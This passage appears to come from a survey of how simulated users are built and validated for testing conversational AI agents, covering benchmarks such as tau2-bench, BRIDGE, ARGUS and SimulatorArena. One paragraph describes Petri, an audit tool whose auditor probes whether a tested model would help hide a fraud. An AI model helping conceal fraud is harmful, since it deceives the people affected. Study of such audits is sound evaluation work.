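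EvolIF, a benchmark by Jia and colleagues, uses a script that can continue indefinitely. A program keeps track of the topics and the requirements in force for each. At every turn it continues the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and it can add, change or remove requirements. For example, the user asks for a book-review rubric that starts with a quotation, then for exactly three bullet points, and after a change of topic returns to the rubric and asks for five. To prevent contradictions, the program allows only one requirement at a time from each of 12 groups. A language model writes the user turns, and automatic checks send faulty ones back to it or, after three attempts, to a person.

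The model's replies affect when the conversation ends but don't change what the user says. The user starts with three points of patience, loses one after each failed turn and regains all three after a success, so three failures in a row end the test. The user's turns still make sense because they refer only to the user's own earlier requests. But the user never complains about a mistake, such as getting two bullet points after asking for three.

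GPT-5, the best of the ten models in the study and no longer current, lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement on 73% of turns. If each turn failed independently with probability f = 0.27, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row would be

(1 − f³) / [(1 − f) f³] ≈ 68

The much shorter actual length shows that failures came in clusters or became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5 succeeded on only 29% of turns that followed a failure. One likely reason is that a requirement the model can't meet often stays in force. Another may be that the user doesn't mention the failure.

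### Forking from a real prefix

Forking keeps the start of a real conversation and has a simulated user continue it. The tester cuts the recording after a user turn and uses the whole recording, including the part after the cut, to write a scenario for the simulated user. The tested model replies to the part before the cut, as in resampling, but the simulated user can then respond.

The best place to cut depends on what the tester wants to preserve. If the cut comes right after the first user turn, the prefix contains no borrowed replies, but only the opening request is real. A later cut keeps more of the real user's writing and more of another model's replies. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that those borrowed replies affect the outcome. They took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and had each model write the final reply from the other's history. In about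 60% of cases in each direction, the result changed to match that of the model that had produced the history. No result changed when models continued their own histories. These tests scored only the final reply, so a model might recover, or do worse, over several live turns after the cut.

The recording also leaves gaps in the scenario because it doesn't show how the user would have answered questions the original assistant never asked. The simulated user has to invent those answers or say it has no preference.

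### Three repairs of the booking

In the booking example, the new model first asks "Which city?" and later lists three Italian restaurants and asks the user to choose. The table shows how each method might handle both replies. The fork comes after the first user turn.

| Method | After "Which city?" | After the list of restaurants | Standard given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | "There will be six of us." | "One with a table at 8:30, please." | Some reproducibility and validity |
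| Conditional script | "Leeds." | "The first one with a table at 8:30, please." | Low cost, and validity when no rule fits |
| Forking | "Leeds, please." | Any choice that fits the scenario | Reproducibility and low cost |

Rewriting makes "six" unambiguous but still doesn't answer the question about the city, because the user doesn't mention Leeds until the next recorded turn. A rewriter that moves Leeds forward is partly simulating the user. Rewriting also makes user turns differ between models, although the recording still limits how much.

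The conditional script follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same answer to the same reply. But its author has to anticipate replies, such as a model offering several restaurants, and write rules for them. The simulated user in a fork needs no such rule, but it might choose a different restaurant in each run, so the tester needs several runs to tell whether a model is better or just lucky.

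The methods also differ in how they treat a model that doesn't request the details it needs. If the model's reply is only "Sure, I'll find you something nice!", rewriting still gives it the number of guests, then the city and the cuisine. A script that releases facts only on request gives it none of these, so the model will either book without them or run out of turns. In a fork, the outcome depends on whether the simulated user's instructions allow the user to volunteer information.

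## How a simulated user works

After each reply from the tested model, a simulated user has to assess what the reply means for its goal, choose what to do next, write the next message, and determine whether to end the conversation. Designs differ mainly in how many of these steps use a language model and how many use fixed rules.

### The scenario and the loop

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) splits a scenario into four fields: why the customer is calling, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and instructions. In one airline scenario, the customer wants the same flight from Chicago to Philadelphia as on May 10 but doesn't know its number. She will pay up to $500 for two seats and will give up the second seat only if they cost more than that. If the agent asks, she says she wants a one-way ticket. Listing what she doesn't know helps because the language model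 playing her might otherwise make up a flight number.

Write G for the scenario, hₜ for the history up to the user's turn t, and rₜ for the tested model's reply. The simplest simulated user writes its next turn in one step:

qₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | G, hₜ, rₜ)

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call this design stateless. At every turn, the language model has to work out again from the transcript what it has already said and what it still needs. A stateful design keeps a record Sₜ of the user's progress and updates it before writing anything:

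Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, G, hₜ, rₜ)

qₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | Sₜ, G, hₜ, rₜ)

Here Φ is whatever updates the record, which can be a language model, a set of rules or a mixture.

In the restaurant booking, the scenario would list Leeds, six guests and Italian food as known facts, and the available tables as unknown. The instructions would be to give facts when asked, take the later table if there is a choice, and stop once the assistant has confirmed the booking.

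The user opens by asking for a table on Friday evening. When the model asks "Which city?", the program finds the answer among the known facts and replies "Leeds, please", without yet giving the number of guests or the cuisine. The model asks for both, then offers three Italian restaurants, each with tables at 7:00 and 8:30. The scenario doesn't specify a preference among the restaurants, so the user can pick any of them, but it has to take the 8:30 table.

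If the model asks for a phone number and the scenario doesn't include one, the simulated user should decline to give one instead of inventing it. It is also easy to end the conversation too early. When the model asks "Shall I book it?", the simulated user should say yes and wait. If the program ends the conversation with that reply, the model has no turn in which to make the booking, and the grader records a failure.

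### A goal in a prompt

The original τ-bench gave a language model a short paragraph with the customer's identity, request and manner, such as "You are concise", and left everything else to the model. τ²-bench is still stateless, but it added the four fields and a list of general rules. Under these rules, the simulated user should release information gradually, never invent any, and perform one action at a time. The simulated user ends the conversation with one of three markers, which mean that it has reached its goal, that the agent has transferred it to someone else, or that the scenario doesn't cover the situation.

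τ²-bench also added a telecom domain in which the user has a simulated phone with 30 functions. In one scenario, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. When the agent asks about the phone's status, the user runs a status check and reports the result. The facts come from a program that tracks the phone's state, so the language model has less to make up. To keep the user from repairing the phone by itself, the prompt allows an action only when the agent has requested it.

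Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for simulator errors. In these conversations, gpt-4.1 was both the user and the agent. An error is critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | With a critical error | With only harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

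The telecom user makes fewer errors overall, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Critical errors occurred in three telecom conversations and six retail ones, which is too few to tell whether the two differ. In all eight telecom errors, the user sent the transfer marker before the agent had made the transfer.

In the other two domains, most critical errors came from ending the conversation too soon or leaving out a constraint. For example, in one airline scenario, the simulated user was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but it carried on with the booking.

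These rates limit how high an agent can score. If 13% of airline conversations are impossible to complete, even a perfect agent can't score much above 87%. This limit is approximate, because a different agent or a different model playing the user would lead to different errors.

When gpt-4.1 received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself, with no user involved, it solved 18 percentage points more of the telecom tasks. That gap is three times the rate of critical simulator errors, so most of it probably comes from the difficulty of guiding a user through a repair rather than from those errors.

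Later versions report fewer errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests agents that must search a company's documents, found critical user errors in 4 of 194 conversations (about 2%). The tasks are different, so the lower rate may not be due to a better simulator.

Many of the original τ-bench tasks were also faulty. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists a cleaned airline set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The others had wrong answer keys, vague descriptions, or requests that the airline's policy forbids. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added corrections from outside users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Wrong answer keys and faulty simulated users have the same effect on a score, so older results for these domains mix both kinds of error.

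### One piece of the task per turn

The language model does much less in sharded simulation, which *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* introduced as a way to turn ordinary test questions into conversations. The researchers cut each question into pieces called shards. For example, a school maths problem about snowballs becomes an opening question, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and four further facts, such as how many snowballs he can make in an hour.

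The user always opens with the main question. At each later turn, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the conversation, picks the remaining shard that fits best, and rewords it without changing its content. It releases at most one shard per turn. Whenever the assistant attempts an answer, a program extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

The models of early 2025 averaged 90% when they received the whole question at once and 65% in these conversations. The drop occurred even though the scoring favours guessing, since a model that attempts an answer at every turn needs only one of them to be right. To check that splitting the questions hadn't lost information, the researchers also put all the shards into a single message.

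The researchers inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring programs in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%. The τ²-bench figures are higher, but its users have to follow conditions, react to offers and decide when to stop, while a sharded user only picks the next item from a list.

Papers disagree about whether the user in sharded simulation is reactive. Chen and colleagues mark it as not reactive in their table of benchmarks, although a cross there means only that reactivity isn't a main aim of the design. Sharded simulation still counts as live interaction, because the user reads the reply before choosing a shard. If the model's reply in the booking example is "Which city?", the user can choose the shard that contains Leeds.

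But the model's reply affects only the order and wording of the facts. The simulated user never complains, corrects a mistake or chooses between two offers. Sharded simulation therefore avoids most of the unanswered questions that occur in replay, but, like replay, it gives the facts even to a model that never asks for them.

### Rules for the decision

BRIDGE, the simulated user in Chen and colleagues' TurnFlow benchmark, divides each turn among three modules:

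1. A language model reads the reply. It records what the assistant did, what it asked, which of the user's current requirements it met or violated, and what information is still missing.
2. Fixed rules choose the user's move from a list in order of priority. The moves include correcting the assistant, supplying information, pointing out a contradiction, adding a constraint and closing the topic.
3. Another call to a language model puts the move into words that suit the user's persona.

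The scenario also lists the user's aims in order, each with the facts the user should disclose at that stage. The last aim is usually a request with a trap, which the assistant can spot only by combining facts from several earlier turns. Two models that make the same mistake in different words should get the same response from the user, because the rules take only the first module's summary as input.

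Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler users on 40 scenarios. The *prompt-only* user received the whole scenario and decided for itself what to say, much as in τ-bench. For the *preassigned* user, the instructions for each turn were fixed before the conversation, and a language model put them into words. A conversation passed if the user disclosed all the important facts, made the final request at the right point, and did not contradict itself or give away the solution.

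| Simulated user | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 3 of 40 |
| Preassigned | 14 of 40 |
| BRIDGE | 35 of 40 |

In one scenario, a parent has to choose a children's camp that costs no more than 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. Only Camp Gamma fits, and the trap is that the parent asks for Camp Beta. The prompt-only user moved the swimming lesson and raised the budget until Beta was acceptable. The preassigned user said that Gamma was the only option, then chose Beta in its last turn. BRIDGE's user mentioned a neighbour's good experience with Beta and then asked for it, leaving the assistant to notice the problem.

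The gap is far too large to be chance, but it measures how faithfully the simulated users follow the scenario, not how realistic they are. Real parents do stretch their budgets. The criteria also match what BRIDGE was built to do, and a benchmark without a trap at the end would penalize the prompt-only user less. Even BRIDGE spoiled the test in one conversation out of eight. Its rules make it less dependent on the language model inside it. When Chen and colleagues swapped that model for either of two others, no tested model's pass rate changed by more than 4 points on 100 scenarios.

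ARGUS instead records the scenario as a stack of tasks, with the current one on top. A language model updates the stack using only four operations: add a task, remove a finished one, change one because a condition has come true, or wait. In the booking example, the question "Which city?" puts "give the city" on top of "book a table". Once the user has answered, the program removes "give the city", leaving "book a table" on top. After the stack is updated, a second call to the language model writes the user's turn.

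Zheng, Jiang and colleagues had a judge model compare ARGUS with τ²-bench's own simulator on retail tasks. ARGUS broke one of the scenario's rules of behaviour 21.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for τ²-bench's simulator, and failed to pursue its whole goal 10.6% of the time, compared with 18.5%. The difference was smaller for ending the conversation too soon, at 6.4% compared with 8.4%. A stack seems to help a simulated user remember its goals more than it helps it recognise when the assistant has finished.

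### Users who change their goals

The users described so far mostly want the same thing throughout the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* describes a user's intent as a task with a set of details. The user can then *reveal* a new detail, *revise* an earlier one, or *switch* to a related task.

The researchers build each conversation backwards from a test question with a known answer. The full question describes what the user wants by the end, and a language model invents earlier details and tasks that could lead up to it. For the restaurant booking, the user might begin by asking for restaurant suggestions in York, change the city to Leeds, and then ask for a table. Because the conversation ends at the original request, the original answer key still applies.

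With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths and from 86% to 80% on software repair. Some of the largest drops had causes other than losing track of the user. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on the software tasks, where it easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. DeepSeek V3.2, which was allowed 200, stayed at 76%.

By default, a program schedules all the simulated user's changes in advance and words them from templates with stock openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", so the interaction is scripted rather than live. For example, the change from York to Leeds arrives on schedule even if the model being tested has already booked a table in York. An optional language model can reword each turn to suit the last reply, but the content stays the same.

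BRIDGE's users also change their plans, but they respond to the assistant as they do. In TurnFlow's "scope creep" scenarios, the user's plan grows until it is no longer feasible. For example, a bakery owner with two part-time employees begins with a small partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. The assistant passes only if it recognises that the bakery can't do all this.

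Nine recent models passed 87–96% of the scenarios that only required them to keep track of changing facts. They passed an average of 24.6% of the scope creep scenarios. That low figure partly reflects the benchmark's standard for when an assistant should stop helping and object, and some users might prefer a plan with warnings. Human reviewers accepted 87 of 100 scenarios on all three checks, including whether the pass criteria were fair.

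### Difficult users and auditors

A persona changes how the simulated user communicates but not the user's goal. τ²-bench has an easy persona, a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and a hard one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing, gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Each task had only one persona, assigned at random, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this pattern.

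*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) writes personas automatically. For each task, a program writes descriptions of several users who differ in traits such as terseness, scepticism, frustration and vagueness. It adds each description to the simulator's prompt without changing the task or its success criteria. A language model repeatedly edits this program, keeping versions whose users more closely resemble real ones on 19 measures, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back.

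Difficult personas usually lower success rates, but the agent doesn't cause every failure. *CUEing User Simulators* reports that an agent succeeded in 39% of τ²-bench conversations with these generated personas, and in 66% after the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment. Those failures therefore made up about 41% of all the conversations (1 − 0.39/0.66). With real people in the user's role, the same correction raised success from 61% to 75%, so the share was about 19%. A tester who looks only at the raw score would blame the agent for many failures that the persona caused.

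Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, replaces the customer with an *auditor*, a language model whose instructions describe something to look for, such as whether the tested model would help hide a fraud. The auditor writes the user's turns, and it can also write the system prompt and the results of the model's tool calls. If one approach doesn't work, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

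An auditor has no booking to complete, so it can't fail by leaving out a constraint. But it adapts its pressure to each model, so one model may face a harder test than another.

### How simulator faults change the score

Some faults make the tested model look worse than it is, and others make it look better.

| Fault | In the restaurant booking | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing facts too early | The opening request includes the city, cuisine and number of guests | Too high |
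| Inventing facts | The user adds a budget of £20 a head | Usually too low |
| Solving the task | The user points out the only restaurant that meets every condition | Too high |
| Endless patience | The user answers the same question five times | Too high |
| Ending too soon | The user says "Yes, book it" and leaves | Too low |
| Dropping part of the goal | The user accepts 7:00 although 8:30 is free | Too low |

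If the simulated user reveals facts too early, the test can't show whether the model would have asked for them. An invented fact usually lowers the model's score because the grader expects a particular final state, and a model that respects an invented £20 budget may book the wrong restaurant. It can also raise the score, for example if the user makes up a confirmation that the model needed. Excessive patience is harder to notice because no single turn looks wrong. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of spoken customer service, acknowledges that its simulated caller is more patient than real callers and has a perfect memory.

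To see the combined effect, let s be the model's success rate with a faultless user. Let a be the probability that a fault ruins a conversation that would have succeeded, and b the probability that a fault rescues one that would have failed. Then

observed score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a and b are the same for two models, the measured gap between their scores is the real gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, but their order stays the same. With a = 0.12 and b = 0.10, a real gap of 20 points is measured as 15.6.

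But b may well differ between models. Suppose a careful model has a true success rate of 80% and a careless one has 70%, because the careless one often fails to ask for facts. A user who reveals everything early turns those failures into successes. If b is 0.5 for the careless model and 0.1 for the careful one, with a = 0.12 for both, the careless model scores 76.6% and the careful one 72.4%.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) comes close to isolating the simulated user's effect on results, because the assistant in its tests almost never made a mistake. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time and the right arguments 99.67% of the time. Yet 137 of 500 workflows failed with a baseline simulator, compared with 34 with the researchers' own, so the same nearly perfect assistant would have scored about 73% with the first and 93% with the second. Half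 of the baseline's faults were departures from the goal, such as skipping a step or moving to a fallback option too early.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 32.6% to 64.4%, depending on the simulator's design and the language model playing the user. Replacing τ²-bench's simulator with ARGUS raised success on retail tasks for all six language models they tried in that role, but lowered it on airline tasks for four of the six.

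One possible reason for the airline result is that the older simulator had been helping the agent, for example by giving in when the agent struggled. The judge model found that the simulated user broke a rule in 48–61% of successful conversations with the simpler simulators and 34% with ARGUS. Not all of these were false successes, since the judge counted any broken rule and many would have made no difference to the outcome.

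Testers can also check the simulated user for faults after the conversation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, has a judge model check whether the simulated caller made extra requests, repeated ones that the agent had already fulfilled, or hung up before the agent could act. It reruns the conversations that fail. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), another voice benchmark, discarded 305 calls in which the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions, along with 97 that had wrong verdicts or lost connections. Only 36 of these 402 calls had counted as passes. Removing all 402 raised the overall completion rate from 27.2% to 29.1% and left the order of the top five systems unchanged.

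VAmoS removed passed calls as well as failed ones. Checking only the failed calls would keep every success that the caller's mistakes had made easier, which would inflate the scores. Even checking all calls can distort a comparison if some models cause the caller to make more mistakes than others. A model that asks four questions at once may confuse the simulated user more often, particularly on long tasks, and discarding those conversations would leave that model with an easier test.

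## Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated user can respond to whatever the model says, which avoids the mismatches of replay. But it also replaces the recorded person, so the quality of the test depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one.

### Three tests of a simulator

Researchers check simulated users in three ways. Some check whether the *messages look human*, usually by asking a judge to tell a real message from a simulated one. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. Others check whether the simulated user *reacts as people do*, for example whether it reveals facts at the same pace, objects to the same mistakes and stops at the same point. A third check is whether testing models with simulated users produces the same *scores and ranking* as testing them with people.

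A simulator can pass the first test and fail the third, because the outcome usually depends on a few decisions rather than on wording. In the restaurant booking, a simulated user might write "leeds pls", as a hurried person would, and then accept the 7:00 table although 8:30 was free. A judge reading its messages would have no reason to suspect a simulator, but the booking fails. Another simulated user might write "I would like to confirm that the city is Leeds" and make every decision correctly. Most models would then get the right score, even though any judge could tell that the user was simulated.

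Simulator faults can also distort scores without changing how models rank, because the ranking can change only if the faults help some models more than others. An experiment that tests only one model can't show whether the faults have this uneven effect, so it can't show whether rankings are reliable.

### Messages that look human

*SimulatorArena* is based on 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on a maths problem or a document with one of nine assistants and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the same assistants, and a GPT-4o judge rated the assistants. In the maths conversations, the simulated user wrote about 90 words per message with an ordinary prompt, while people wrote about 16.

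The researchers then added a length limit, a profile of the person, or both. A profile could cover writing style (such as grammar and spelling), interaction style (such as how often the person asks for clarification), or everything known about the person. The table compares some of these versions on the first and third tests. "Distance from chance" is the gap between 50% and a judge model's accuracy in picking out the real user, so lower is better. The last column is the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings.

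| Task | Added to the prompt | Distance from chance | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Nothing | 12.8 points | 0.61 |
| Maths | Writing style and length limit | 5.1 | 0.63 |
| Maths | Interaction style | 14.5 | 0.77 |
| Documents | Nothing | 38.0 | 0.55 |
| Documents | Length limit | 10.6 | 0.71 |
| Documents | Interaction style and length limit | 6.8 | 0.64 |
| Documents | Full profile | 31.8 | 0.70 |

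In maths, the most convincing imitation agreed with human ratings barely more than the plain prompt. The version that agreed most was slightly easier to spot as simulated than the plain prompt. For documents, a simple length limit agreed with human ratings as well as the full profile. Each correlation covers only 27 groups of conversations, so small differences mean little, but the two columns clearly measure different things.

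Training a simulator on a person's real messages makes its messages much harder to tell from that person's than prompting does. For PALATE, their role-play benchmark, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, using conversations from a collection of about 1,000 messages per person. On held-out conversations, the simulator wrote the person's next message at each point, and a judge model chose which of the real and simulated messages was human. The judge chose the trained simulator's message in 56.1% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for a prompted model and 24.2% for a prompted model with a written profile.

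The rate for individual volunteers ranged from 48% to 68%. A rate of 68% indicates an imperfect match, because the judge could partly tell the two apart but preferred the simulator's version.

Five volunteers can't represent everyone who uses role-play chatbots. In the test, every simulated message also followed a real conversation, so one odd message couldn't lead to another. That could happen in PALATE's main evaluation, where the simulator has no real conversation to follow. The comparison also covers only replies that contain text, so it doesn't show whether the simulator leaves a conversation when the person would have.

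Simulated users can also pass for human with human judges while differing from real people in other ways. Annotators mistook the generated personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* for real people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as they mistook the standard simulators. But in *CUEing User Simulators*, the agent succeeded much less often with these personas than with real people.

### Reactions to what the model does

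*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the source of the τ-USI data, reports the largest comparison of behaviour. In it, 451 people and 31 simulated users played the customer in the same airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The table shows how often people and one of the simulators, GPT-4o, did four things, as a share of user turns.

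| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Writes three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Uses a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The differences in the first two rows are mostly about style, but the one in the last row can change the outcome. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer said so, gave another number, and then repeated "Wrong reservation" when that was wrong too. The simulated customer learned that a booking was not the New York to Chicago trip it wanted, apologised, and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway, which would have cost a real customer money.

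These rates come from matching words and phrases in all user turns, not only those that follow an agent's mistake. They show that simulated users suggest alternatives more often, but not whether they do so because the agent has failed.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies longer projects in which the agent produces something, such as an app or a design. In one, the user wants a package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, and another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". In another project, the real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user named the faulty function calls and told the agent how to fix them. A simulated user that diagnoses faults this way makes a weak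 agent look better, because it does part of the agent's work.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of simulator quality detect such behaviour. They planted ten faults in a simulated user, one at a time, such as telling it to approve broken work, favour one agent, or pursue a different goal. They then compared the resulting conversations with fault-free ones from the same starting point. Of four existing sets of measures, two detected six faults each, one detected five, and the behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. All four missed the user that favoured one agent.

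The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults. The standard is also lenient, since a fault counts as detected if any one measure falls reliably, however slightly. Their best measure was of little use for sorting individual conversations, because a threshold that passed 5% of the faulty ones passed only 10% of the sound ones.

One fault the researchers introduced on purpose made the simulated users look more human. The normal simulator wrote more turns than real people do. Cutting its conversations short brought their length and mix of messages closer to the human figures, even though the simulated users were now leaving before the work was finished.

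### Success rates with people and with simulators

In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models simulating users made the agent look better than it was. The four models trained to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

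The study combines six measures into one index out of 100: four for behaviour, one for agreement with people's ratings, and one for agreement with their success rates. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Because the index is an average, it can hide disagreement between the three kinds of measure. Among the eight proprietary models in the main comparison, GPT-5.1 was closest to people in its reactions to errors but furthest from them in success rates. GPT-4o had the closest success rates but the second-lowest score for style.

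The researchers compare success rates using an adapted *calibration error*. They group the tasks by difficulty, take the gap between simulated and human success at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. But errors within a level can cancel out, so the simulator and the people may have succeeded at different tasks.

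Trying to fix the behaviour with instructions made the results worse. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The researchers tried only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

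In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulator represents some people better than others. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They recruited nine groups of people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

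By construction, the agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated users. With Americans it was 45.2%. The averages were close because large errors in opposite directions cancelled, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

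Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five runs with a simulated user, and some tasks will meet that test by bad luck. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail all five runs about 16% of the time (0.692⁵). Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap across three tasks, but the researchers should have used a fresh set of simulated runs to assign the difficulty levels.

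The differences between groups of people don't have this problem, because everyone drew on the same tasks.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among those aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 points. The first group was White and the second Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences. The gap remained, though, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A single simulated user can't match both American groups, so anyone who claims that it behaves "like people" has to specify which group they mean.

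The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Rankings

Neither of these studies had people talk to more than one agent, so neither tests rankings. *SimulatorArena* does, with nine assistants. Its main correlations, 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents, were calculated across 27 groups, because the researchers split each assistant's conversations by maths difficulty or document type. The correlations therefore reflect differences between tasks as well as between assistants.

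The correlation over the nine assistants alone is more relevant to someone choosing a model. For maths, it was 0.85–0.97 across the simulator prompts, and the plain prompt did best. It was only 0.17–0.47 for documents.

The spread of the human ratings may explain this. In maths, they ran from 5.6 for the worst assistant to 8.4 for the best. For documents, seven of the nine assistants scored between 8.45 and 8.82, so close that another group of people might have ranked them differently. The simulated users did identify the two weaker assistants, and a correlation that accounts for the size of the gaps was at least 0.86 for documents too.

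These results may make the profiles look slightly better than they are, because the researchers extracted each profile from the human conversation that the simulator was supposed to match. If a person became frustrated with a poor assistant, the profile could record frustration as a trait, and the simulated user would then act frustrated with the same assistant because of its profile rather than the assistant's behavior. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included this problem among their planted faults.

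They also provide newer evidence on rankings. They ran six simulators on 351 real projects with nine agents and compared the resulting agent rankings with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. A judge model had labelled how satisfied the users in those sessions seemed, so this reference ranking isn't based on direct human ratings. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Simulated user | Agreement on ranking | Similar behaviour overall | Faithful to the individual user |
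|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's design | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's design | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator whose ranking of the agents best matched the reference was not the most lifelike on either measure of behaviour. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the reference, compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties the best simulator ordered 30 pairs correctly and Sonnet 5 ordered 26. That difference is small, and the simulators also used different underlying models. Even the best simulator ordered about one pair in six incorrectly.

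### Tests with live people

Most such studies recruit people online, give them a scenario, and have them chat with a model until they consider the task finished. A survey often follows. To compare models fairly, researchers assign participants at random, so that the more patient or knowledgeable ones don't all get the same model. They can score the outcome with the same automatic check they use in simulation, and also ask the participant about it.

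People and τ-bench's automatic check often disagree about whether a task succeeded. In the conversations collected by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that the check counted as failures. They judged 33% of the cases it counted as successes to be failures or only partly successful. People can't see the database, so some probably missed real mistakes, and some τ-bench tasks have faulty answer keys. Still, a simulator that reproduced the automatic score perfectly would provide little information about whether customers were satisfied.

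*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised study of medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants received scenarios written by doctors and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

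| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't use a correct suggestion from the model. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, and their results didn't predict where people would fail. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can easily recognise a medical term in the reply. The three models are now old and newer models' questions may be better, so the exact figures probably don't apply today. But the study shows that simulated and real users can differ this much when the user has to understand and act on the answer.

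People who follow a scenario are still acting. They have no symptoms and no money at stake, and they may misread their instructions. Records of actual use avoid these problems. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six researchers, including the first author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

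A judge model searched the conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier missed. They found three cases of self-harm risk in which the user received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The three cases make up 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge flagged. The researchers call this a lower bound because nobody reviewed the conversations that the judge did not flag.

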